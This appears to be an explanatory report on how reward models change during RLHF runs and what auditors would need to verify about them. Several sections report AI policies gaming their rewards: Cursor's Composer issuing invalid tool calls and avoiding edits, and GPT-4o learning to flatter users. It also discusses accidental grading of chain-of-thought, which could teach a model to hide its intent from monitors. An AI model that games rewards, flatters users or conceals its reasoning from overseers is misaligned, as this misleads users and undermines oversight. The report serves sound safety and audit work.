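# Declaring reward models that are retrained or refreshed during online RLHF runs

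## What is a reward model, and why is it replaced during training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People mark which of two answers they prefer, and these marked pairs are called the comparison data. A second model, the reward model, learns from the comparison data to score any answer. The developer then trains the language model, which researchers call the policy, to write answers that score well. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

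Developers often use more than one reward model while training a policy. They collect new comparisons, fit a new version, and replace the old one with it. We call each replacement a refresh. There are good technical reasons to refresh, but doing so partway through training changes which answers earn a reward. That complicates the work of anyone outside the company who has to confirm how it trained its model.

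### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning needs far more scored attempts than people could supply by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this by training a reward function to stand in for the human judge. They trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the learned reward function scored the rest.

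The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(a) and R(b) are the scores of two answers to the same question, then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{R(b)-R(a)}}$$

If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will pick a about 73% of the time. When a person picks a, training slightly widens the gap between the scores. When a person picks b, training narrows the gap by more, because the prediction was further off. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reflect what the labellers tend to like.

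The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so two reward models fitted separately have no common zero point. If the average reward jumps after a refresh, the policy may have improved, or the new reward model may give higher scores to the same responses.

The labels are noisy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that researchers at their company, Anthropic, agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

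With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise the score minus a penalty for straying from where it began:

$$\text{total reward} = R(\text{answer}) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The number λ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

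With the same two answers, a starting policy that gives answer a 20% of the time has an average score of 1.2. A policy that always gives answer a would average 2, with a divergence of about 1.61. If λ is 1, its net reward is 0.39, which is worse than the 1.2 from not training. The highest net reward, 1.30, comes from giving answer a about 40% of the time. If λ is 0.001, the penalty for always giving answer a is less than 0.002, so the policy can give it every time. Bai and colleagues used this value and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. λ can therefore matter as much as the reward model, and changing it can change what a policy learns even if the reward model stays the same.

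In most reinforcement learning, the reward is a fixed part of the environment, like the scoring rules of a game. Lambert points out that in RLHF the designer builds and controls the reward.

### Why a fixed reward model stops working

A reward model estimates human preferences and is fitted only to the answers in its comparison data. Training pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

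Length is the standard example. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton imagine comparison data in which the longer answer is always better. The reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They had seen this in other experiments, where policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Bai and colleagues give a different example, in which they wrote two answers by hand to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other was a fluent explanation with subtle errors. Their reward models strongly preferred the second. All the answers in the comparison data had come from language models, so a human-written bluff may have been unlike anything the reward models were trained on.

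To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed a "true" preference that they could consult as often as they liked. They let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and fitted smaller reward models to those labels. Then they trained policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score as well. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, even as the policies pushed the small models' scores higher. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

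$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α captures the early gain and β the later damage. Over-optimisation is the name for this pattern, in which a policy gets better by the measure that trains it while getting worse by the measure that people care about. A KL penalty did not cure it. In these experiments the penalty acted like stopping early: the policy halted sooner on the same curve, though the researchers warned that the result might depend on their settings.

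Bai's team looked for the same problem in data from real people. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and checked it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. This test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same labellers and the same kinds of answers, and it would miss any mistake the two reward models shared.

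Could a developer just collect more comparisons at the start? It helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

with M the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, moving the policy further buys nothing and risks over-optimisation. They checked the dependence on M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again with a large reward model in place of human judges, and the curve fitted closely. Five hundred times as much data raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. All of those comparisons were between answers from one fixed starting policy, however, so the result is about more data of the same kind. Aouad and colleagues leave comparisons that adapt to the policy for later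 work.

A fixed reward does not always fail. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a fixed reward through training runs of 25,600 samples each, and the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. However, the tasks had an answer key, and the policy was small (1.7 billion parameters). When human preference is the only standard, Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable because the reward is a learned approximation. On the evidence so far, this view seems right for open-ended conversation but too strong for tasks with a checkable answer.

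### Asking again about newer answers

The natural remedy for a policy that has moved away from the comparison data is to collect comparisons on its current answers. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017. Their system ran three processes at once: the policy acted and learned from the current reward predictor, people compared short clips of its recent behaviour, and the predictor kept updating on all the comparisons so far. When they gathered feedback only at the beginning, the results were poor and sometimes odd. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same moves.

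In 2022 Bai and colleagues applied the idea to a chat assistant. The work is history now, but the procedure is simple enough to serve as a reference case:

1. Train the best policy available and let crowdworkers compare its answers.
2. Mix the new comparisons with the old ones and fit new reward models.
3. Train new policies against those reward models, then go back to the first step.

They did this roughly weekly for about five weeks. They called it "iterated online RLHF" but noted that "online" usually means that one model keeps training as new data arrives. They instead trained a new policy in each round. In the 2017 system, the reward predictor changed while the same policy was still learning from it.

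This distinction changes what there is to record. Under the 2022 scheme, a developer can list the reward models, and each stays constant throughout a training run. The reward predictor in the 2017 scheme changes during the run, so any file labeled "the reward model" is a snapshot of one moment.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained with fresh comparisons, but those assistants had also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To isolate the effect of the fresh comparisons, Bai's team ran a controlled test on helpfulness alone. They trained one policy against a reward model fitted to about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. They trained a second against a reward model fitted to a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the original collection; rejection sampling, in which an earlier reward model picks the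 best of several candidate answers; and the newer policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

That is decent evidence that newer comparisons are more useful than additional old ones. It is weaker evidence that the newest policy's answers in particular are more useful, since a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The crowdworker pool also changed over the project and probably improved, so some of the gain may come from better labels.

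The last reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, predicted people's choices correctly on 74% of base comparisons, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the newer policies. Bai and colleagues read the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. An outsider who saw only these figures might conclude that the reward model was getting worse.

Gao and colleagues roughly estimated the benefit of refreshing the reward model repeatedly. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, their formula predicts an extra gain of β d log k, so each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount. The gain comes entirely from reducing the damage that β represents. Errors that lower α, such as random noise in the scores, remain. They did not test the estimate, and they expected it to break down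 for very short stages.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows theoretically that collecting comparisons closer to the policy's own answers can reduce the reward model's mismatch, though it gives no rule for how many to collect. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) surveys methods that update the policy and reward model together, including one that feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model. With that kind of method, the text of an answer may not be enough to work out the score it received.

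### What an auditor would have to vouch for

An auditor asked to vouch for "the reward model" is therefore dealing with a sequence of models. Each version determines which answers the policy learns to repeat while that version is in use, so whoever controls it influences how the policy behaves afterwards. If the same policy is trained through several refreshes, the effects of an early version can persist after it is replaced, and inspecting the final version may reveal nothing about them. The reward also depends on more than the models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, counts rubrics, prompts, thresholds and normalisation schemes as parts of the reward function, and advises developers to document and version them with the model. "Reward pathway" is a convenient name for everything between an answer and the number used to train the policy.

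There appears to be no published standard for describing a reward pathway that changes during training. The starting point would be a declaration, which is the developer's statement to an auditor of how it trains a model. It should be specific enough that someone could find it false. "We replace the reward model at most once a week, and only with a version fitted to comparisons from this pool of labellers" is specific enough, because a single early replacement would contradict it. "We update our reward models regularly" is too vague.

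An attestation is a signed statement that some declared fact holds. The signer can be a person, an auditor or a piece of hardware that reports which software it is running. The developer can tie an attestation to a particular file by making a commitment, which means running the file through a hash function and giving the auditor only the short cryptographic fingerprint it produces. The auditor cannot recover the reward model from the fingerprint, but if the developer later produces a different file, the fingerprints will not match. A commitment identifies the file but does not prove that it was ever used to score an answer.

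The last term, "insider", means someone with legitimate access to training, from an engineer to a chief executive, who alters it without authority or in secret. Secrecy alone is enough to meet the definition because a chief executive may have the authority to order almost any change. A signature from the developer can't rule out a change by an insider, since the person who signs may be the one who made it.

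## How often, and in what ways, do reward models change?

Developers change reward models at very different rates. Some work in rounds that last weeks and train a new policy in each. Some research systems update the reward model at every training step. At least one product trains on its users' reactions and can ship a new policy several times a day. An auditor needs to know the rate first, because it determines how many versions there are and how long each stayed in use.

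### Rounds that last weeks

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is a well-documented example. Its chat model went through five rounds of RLHF. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches, eventually more than 1.4 million in total, and trained better reward models as the batches came in. Before each round, it also collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers.

The team used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A short rule decided which of them counted:

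$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt carries a risk tag, or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Changing the safety threshold can change an answer's reward even when neither reward model changes. With a threshold of 0.15, an answer to an untagged prompt that scores 0.20 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness earns 0.90. If someone raises the threshold to 0.25, the same answer earns 0.20. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored below it. The team then rescaled the combined scores to a standard average and spread, a step called whitening, to keep training stable and the KL penalty in proportion.

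Rounds like these produce a fairly orderly series of data batches, reward models and policies, but the published account doesn't always connect them. When the team picked the best of several candidate answers for the policy to imitate, it used "the best reward model accessible at the time of the experiment", and a reader can't match that phrase to a particular file. The team also changed where the candidates came from, which a list of reward models would not show. It trained the third version of the policy only on answers sampled from the second, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Later versions learned from the best answers of all earlier ones, which the team credits with solving the problem, though it gives no figures.

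Training happens in rounds partly because annotation companies deliver their data in batches, as Lambert explains in the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert counts six rounds of preference data for Llama 3.1, five for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron. Short runs also let a team catch problems early. Llama 3.1 used a simple loop in which the policy imitated selected answers and then trained directly on comparisons through direct preference optimisation (DPO). In such a loop, a reward model influences the policy mainly by determining which answers it imitates.

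Much else can change between rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After deploying each version, Meta gathered new data, trained new reward models, and trained the next policy from a Llama 3.1 checkpoint. A cycle lasted between four and six weeks on average, depending on whether the work ended in April or September 2025, since the paper gives both dates.

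Over those cycles, the team revised the questions it asked annotators in response to user feedback, new features and failures it had noticed. Only two core questions remained throughout: whether an answer refused a harmless request, and whether it relied on a stock phrase. The team also switched reinforcement learning algorithms. The KL penalty measured distance from a moving average of the initial policy and later checkpoints, so the reference point shifted as the policy changed.

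Nie and colleagues track the win rate, which is how often a reward model prefers a new policy version's answers to the previous version's. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on prompts from real users but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. In a live test, the share of people engaging barely changed (+0.05%) and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the policy had over-optimised the reward model. They set a ceiling of 65% for win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and engagement rose again over the next three versions.

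A numerical ceiling on the win rate is a good candidate for a declaration, since one version at 66% would break it. But the team refreshed both the reward models and the test prompts as it went along, so a 60% win rate for version 13 and the same rate for version 15 are different measurements. An auditor would need the reward model and the prompts behind each.

In both Meta projects, people supplied most of the judgements. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, refresh the reward model with no new human labels. The current reward model ranks the policy's answers, and the policy trains on the rankings. The researchers then pair an answer from the policy before this training with one from after it, label the newer answer as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs. They discard any pair in which the old reward model scores the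 newer answer lower by at least one standard deviation of the older answers' scores. Then they train the policy again.

This worked well on the usual benchmarks. The policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after the first policy update and to 54.1% after the second. Three rounds of ordinary DPO reached 47.2%. But the old reward model both shaped the newer answers and filtered the pairs, so a mistaken preference could pass from it to the new one without any person having a chance to object. A developer who declares "new comparison data" should therefore also declare who or what supplied the labels.

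### Updates at every training step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, go much faster. They train a policy on maths problems with known answers and update the reward model alongside it. The reward model reads the problem, the policy's answer and the reference answer. One training step goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem in a batch.
2. The reward model scores every answer.
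3. For each problem, the training code subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives answer i the value

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

4. The policy trains to make answers with a positive value more likely and the others less likely, subject to a KL penalty.
5. A rule-based checker identifies the correct answers, and the code picks one at random. A second language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong result, and the checker confirms that the result is wrong.
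6. The reward model trains to widen the gap between its scores for the correct answer and the spoiled one. If a problem yields no valid pair, the code skips it.

The checker suits step 5 because it can supply reliable good examples, even though it would be a harsh grader. In a preliminary test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it recognised only 63% of the correct answers, often because it couldn't read an unusual format.

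Because of step 3, raw scores are a poor measure of how a refresh affected training. If four answers score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the policy trains on the values +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the refreshed reward model scores them 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, the policy trains on the same values, so an auditor comparing the raw scores would see a large change that had no effect on training.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on five maths benchmarks. A policy built on Qwen2.5-1.5B started at an average of about 55% and reached 58.0% with their method, compared with 57.5% when a rule-based checker was the only source of reward. With the same reward model held fixed, the policy's average collapsed to a reported 38.9%, although the five scores in that row average 29.2%. A second policy, Llama-3.2-1B, started at 38.5% and finished at 42.7% with their method, 42.2% with the checker and 24.8% with the fixed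 reward model. In the Qwen run with the fixed reward model, the reward rose sharply to nearly 1.0 at about step 120 while accuracy fell. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5.

This is strong evidence that the fixed reward model was easy to exploit. It also qualifies the result from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, where a fixed reward kept working on tasks with an answer key, because here the reward model had access to the reference answer and still failed. The evidence that updating a reward model beats simple rules is much weaker, since the advantage is about half a point on two small policies and could easily be noise.

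An auditor of this run would have to account for many short-lived versions of the reward model. Ten passes over 10,000 problems in batches of 512 would produce about 195 versions, if the batch size counts problems. Testing a few would not reveal much, because the reward model's accuracy on a separate benchmark stayed around 89.7% and moved by less than half a point throughout the run. The practical alternative to storing every version is to declare the procedure: the initial reward model, the checker, the model that spoils the answers, and the order of the steps.

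In some systems there is no separate reward model to store. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, have an agent comment on its own progress before each action. A positive comment earns 0.1, a negative one costs 0.1, and the total joins the reward for the task itself:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

The weight λ is zero for the first 40 training steps, rises to 1 by step 50, stays there until step 70 and falls back towards zero by step 80. At full weight, twenty positive comments add 2 to the reward, twice the usual reward for completing the task. Every update to the policy also changes how it evaluates itself. With a 4-billion-parameter policy on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 86.7% with ordinary training to 91.4% with the comments alone and 96.9% when the comments also counted towards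 the reward. An auditor who looked only at the end of the run would find λ close to zero and could easily conclude that the agent's self-evaluations had not affected its training.

Other systems keep the same scoring model, a language model, but change its rubric, which is the list of criteria it applies to each answer. Revising a rubric isn't strictly a refresh, because no one retrains a reward model, but it also changes which answers earn a reward. *DR Tulu* (2025) creates new criteria at every training step by contrasting the policy's latest answers, and it caps the number in use. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a policy on a single request for a survey paper, and some of its answers contained Python code. The system added criteria that penalised the code, and the policy produced less of it. The fixed rubric they used for comparison had no criterion about code.

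*HarnessRL* (2026) includes a trace of how one such rubric changed. For a chemistry question, the system replaced an original criterion at step 30 with new ones on hydroxyl groups and coupling chemistry. At step 130 it merged two criteria, deleted another and lowered the weight of the whole task. At step 260 it dropped a criterion on sensitivity and restored the coupling-chemistry criteria, then reduced their weight at step 280. Comparing only the first and last rubrics would miss most of these changes. The trace also shows the system checking whether a new rubric is stricter by applying the old and new rubrics to the same recorded answers while the policy is held fixed. This separates a change in the rubric from a change in the policy.

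Rubric systems differ a lot in how easy they would be to audit. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the rubric and its weights stay constant within each stage of training, and a revised criterion takes effect only after it passes a test on held-out cases. An auditor could name the rubric for each stage and ask for the test results. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer separate good answers from bad ones, but keeps the number of criteria and their maximum scores constant. The reward always lies between 0 and 1, so an auditor couldn't detect a change in criteria from its range. The system also rescores the same answers under the new criteria before it trains on them, so a log needs to record which score was used for training.

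The word "critic" is confusing in this literature because it refers to different kinds of model. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how much reward the policy can still expect, and it trains throughout the run. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts this critic with the reward model, which stays fixed so that the policy has a stable objective. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses "critic" for a model that writes feedback on the policy's drafts and trains in alternation with the policy. "We update the critic continuously" could refer to either kind. The first kind is still part of the reward pathway, since its estimates help set the number used to train on each answer, but it doesn't define what counts as a good answer.

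Changes at this speed may be uncommon. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes rubrics, and the models that generate them, as typically fixed while the policy trains. The experiments by Hong's and Wang's teams used policies of at most 7 billion parameters. This evidence doesn't show whether the largest developers change their reward models this quickly.

### Loops fed by live users

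Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its own model, Composer, on what users do with it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Cursor's software records how people respond to the current version and turns billions of tokens of interaction into reward signals. The team adjusts the model's weights, tests the result for serious regressions, and deploys it if it finds none. A cycle takes about five hours, so people could in principle use four or five versions in a day. The team values the speed because it means nearly all the data comes from the version being trained.

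Composer learned to exploit its reward twice, and the team intervened each time. Composer works on a user's files by issuing commands known as tool calls. The team had been discarding examples with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. The team fixed this by counting invalid tool calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The team noticed that the rate of edits was falling and modified the reward function, but doesn't explain how.

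Jackson and colleagues write about "reward signals" and a "reward function" but do not say that the signals come from a learned reward model. Simple rules applied to users' behaviour might produce them. Cursor's example is therefore good evidence that a policy can change every five hours and that engineers sometimes change the reward by hand along the way, but it is not evidence of a reward model that refreshes that often.

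The arrangement would still be awkward to audit because the users are part of the reward pathway. If a large company with unusual habits signs up, Composer begins to learn from different reactions even though no one at Cursor has edited anything. Each deployed version leaves a file and a set of test results, and both fixes should appear in the code history, but an auditor can't ask last month's users to react again and would have to rely on the logs.

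Meta's character chatbot also learned from live users, but in a form that is easier to inspect, because an auditor can test the models that predict users' reactions. Nie and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether a person would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used the predictions to help select answers for the policy to imitate. They found the raw signals too noisy to serve as the main reward.

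### What a new version inherits

When a developer refreshes a reward model, some of the work from earlier training rounds carries over. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied three choices that control how much in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*: which comparison data to keep, how to combine the new reward model with the old ones, and which weights the policy restarts from.

They ran four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human labellers and compared the policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They fitted a reward model of 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) to these comparisons and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every setting with eight random seeds, and one with four. The 7-billion-parameter model also supplied the "true" score.

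They found that keeping every batch of data worked better than using only the newest batch or a constant-size sample from all the batches. Most of the benefit probably came from quantity, because keeping every batch meant four times as much data by the fourth round, and the constant-size sample did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. However, keeping every batch also leaves mistaken labels from the first round in the data for every later reward model.

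The choice between reward models made less difference. The researchers tried the newest one alone, the average of all the scores so far, the lowest of the scores, and a single model made by averaging the weights. If three successive versions score an answer 2, 3 and 7, the newest gives a reward of 7, the average gives 4 and the lowest gives 2. With small reward models, none of the combinations clearly beat the newest model alone. With larger ones, using the average or the lowest score improved results considerably, bringing them close to those from keeping all the data. A developer who averages scores keeps using the old reward models, so a declaration that names only the current version would leave out most of what determines the reward.

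The policy's starting point in each round mattered a great deal. The policy could restart from the base policy (the policy before any reinforcement learning), continue from the end of the previous round, or start from a blend of the previous round's first and last weights. Restarting from the base policy was the most robust. Policies that continued from the previous round often over-optimised early and did not recover. In the third and fourth rounds, their average true score never rose above zero, while policies that restarted from the base with the same data kept improving. Blending helped on average but did not fix the worst cases. Whatever the choices, the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained.

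These models are small, and their simulated labeller's preferences and instructions never changed, so the effects may differ in size in a commercial system. The result about restarting is still useful to an auditor. Meta restarted from the base model for each version of Llama 2, so a bad reward model could affect a later version only through the data and the selected answers. Hong's method and Cursor's loop keep training the same policy, so they lack that protection. Frequent updates may prevent lasting damage, as Hong's results suggest, but Wolf and colleagues did not test updates that frequent.

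The table lists what can change when a developer refreshes a reward model, and whether the new reward-model file would show it.

| What can change | Where it appears | Would the new file show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hong and colleagues update them at every training step | Yes |
| Comparison data | Shi and colleagues label the newer policy's answer as better, without asking anyone | Only as a difference in the weights |
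| Instructions to labellers or graders | Nie and colleagues revised their annotators' questions; *HarnessRL* rewrites a rubric during the run | Indirectly for labellers, not at all for a rubric |
| Code | Jackson and colleagues began to count broken tool calls as failures | No |
| Combination | *Llama 2* switches between two reward models at a threshold; Wang and colleagues raise and lower a weight on a schedule | No |
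| Normalisation | *Llama 2* whitens the final scores; Hong and colleagues rescale them within each group of answers | No |
| Restart point | Wolf and colleagues compare the base policy, the latest policy and a blend | No |

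## What have unintended changes to rewards shown about developers' own records?

Reward pathways also change in ways that developers do not intend. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal to the training of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and released a version that flattered its users. In May 2026 the company disclosed that some of its graders had received text that its own rules excluded from grading. These incidents are relevant because a declaration can only be as accurate as the developer's knowledge of its own training, which was incomplete in both cases. Neither incident was sabotage, and neither was strictly a refresh, since no one replaced a reward model partway through a run.

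### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers develop many small adjustments to training, test each one separately and combine them in a single model. That model then goes through a final evaluation. The reward comes from several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI notes that both the signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

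The April update combined several changes, including to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

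Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two changes each shift the balance towards flattery by 0.12. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.08, so the policy still learns to be candid. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 and the policy learns to flatter, even though the primary signal is unchanged. If the training code also rescales scores within each group of answers, as Hong's team did, that small lead can affect training as much as a large one.

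OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of tests, including tests of behaviour. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests also seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that its behaviour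 "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' unease and released the update.

OpenAI probably gave its A/B results too much weight. Those tests partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward signal came from the same buttons, so a policy that had learned to win approval would do well on both the tests and the reward. Cursor's engineers caught one of Composer's exploits because they were tracking how often it edited code, but OpenAI had no comparable measure of flattery.

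Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also admitted that its release notes had included too little information about the update, and promised to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. None of these commitments requires OpenAI to disclose which reward signals it uses or how it weights them.

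OpenAI's explanation is also provisional. The company published it on 2 May, a week after the rollout, and called it an "early assessment". It did not publish the weights, or results from retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have shown how much the thumbs signal contributed. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the combined model failed, but only OpenAI's opinion about the cause.

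### Graders that saw the chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. People and monitoring software read the CoT for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Many researchers want to keep it out of the reward because a policy that is penalized for mentioning a plan to cheat may learn to stop mentioning the plan and cheat anyway.

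In an announcement that its president, Greg Brockman (2026), shared on 8 May, OpenAI repeated that its practice is to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. It also disclosed that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading" affecting models it had already released.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and discussed it with the staff who wrote it. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts and produced scores for the reward. In some of the training for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, those transcripts included the policy's chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). Redwood could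 not tell whether that was 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion.

OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects CoT grading and running it over past training. So no check had caught the error during the runs, and it went unnoticed through the training of at least two models. The same system is the main safeguard against a repeat. Redwood hoped it would work but did not report testing it.

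OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the error had done little harm. First, a grader that could see the chain of thought agreed with graders that could not about as often as those graders agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Second, a monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

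Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. The two checks make a large effect unlikely, but both could miss a rare one. Redwood's example is a policy that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a worse score only in those. The policy might learn to stop mentioning the goals without otherwise changing its reasoning, which would leave the monitorability score unchanged. The comparison of graders might also miss the problem. Redwood guesses that a small change of prompt makes graders disagree 3% of the time, and a further disagreement of 1% would be indistinguishable from that noise.

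In this example the grader would penalise 1.5% × 0.1% of trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which looks like an arithmetic error.) Even 15 in a million could matter in a very large run. Redwood suggests that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens (fragments of words), of which 15 in a million would be 150 million. Judging the harm therefore depends heavily on the size of the run, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive.

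OpenAI gave a partial answer by describing experiments in which various amounts of CoT grading did not change several properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested. However, the experiments did not cover rare admissions of bad intent, which a policy might stop making after much less training than it takes to change its general tone.

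When Redwood gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt wherever information was missing, the analysis looked very reasonable. But Redwood called the post "absolutely not convincing" on the assumption that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure readers. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and its staff edited the post to answer Redwood's most important questions. However, an auditor looking for a dishonest insider has to work closer to the more suspicious assumption, because the insider could be one of the people choosing the evidence.

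### The same mistake at Anthropic

Shortly before this review, Redwood had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping the chain of thought out of training. Redwood based this on how readily OpenAI's models described their intent to misbehave, and on hearing that people at the company were working hard on the problem. Both observations may well have been accurate, but neither could have revealed a faulty grader in 1.5% of trajectories.

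The praise appeared in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report that accompanied the model, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had broken this practice in later models. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the code that calculates the reward had access to the chain of thought. The error occurred in training on operating a computer through its screen, on office work, and on a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

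In some cases the code passed the chain of thought to preference models, Anthropic's name for reward models. Each preference model could have been exactly the file that Anthropic meant to use. If Anthropic had given an auditor a commitment to that file beforehand, the fingerprint would have matched, because the error was in the model's input.

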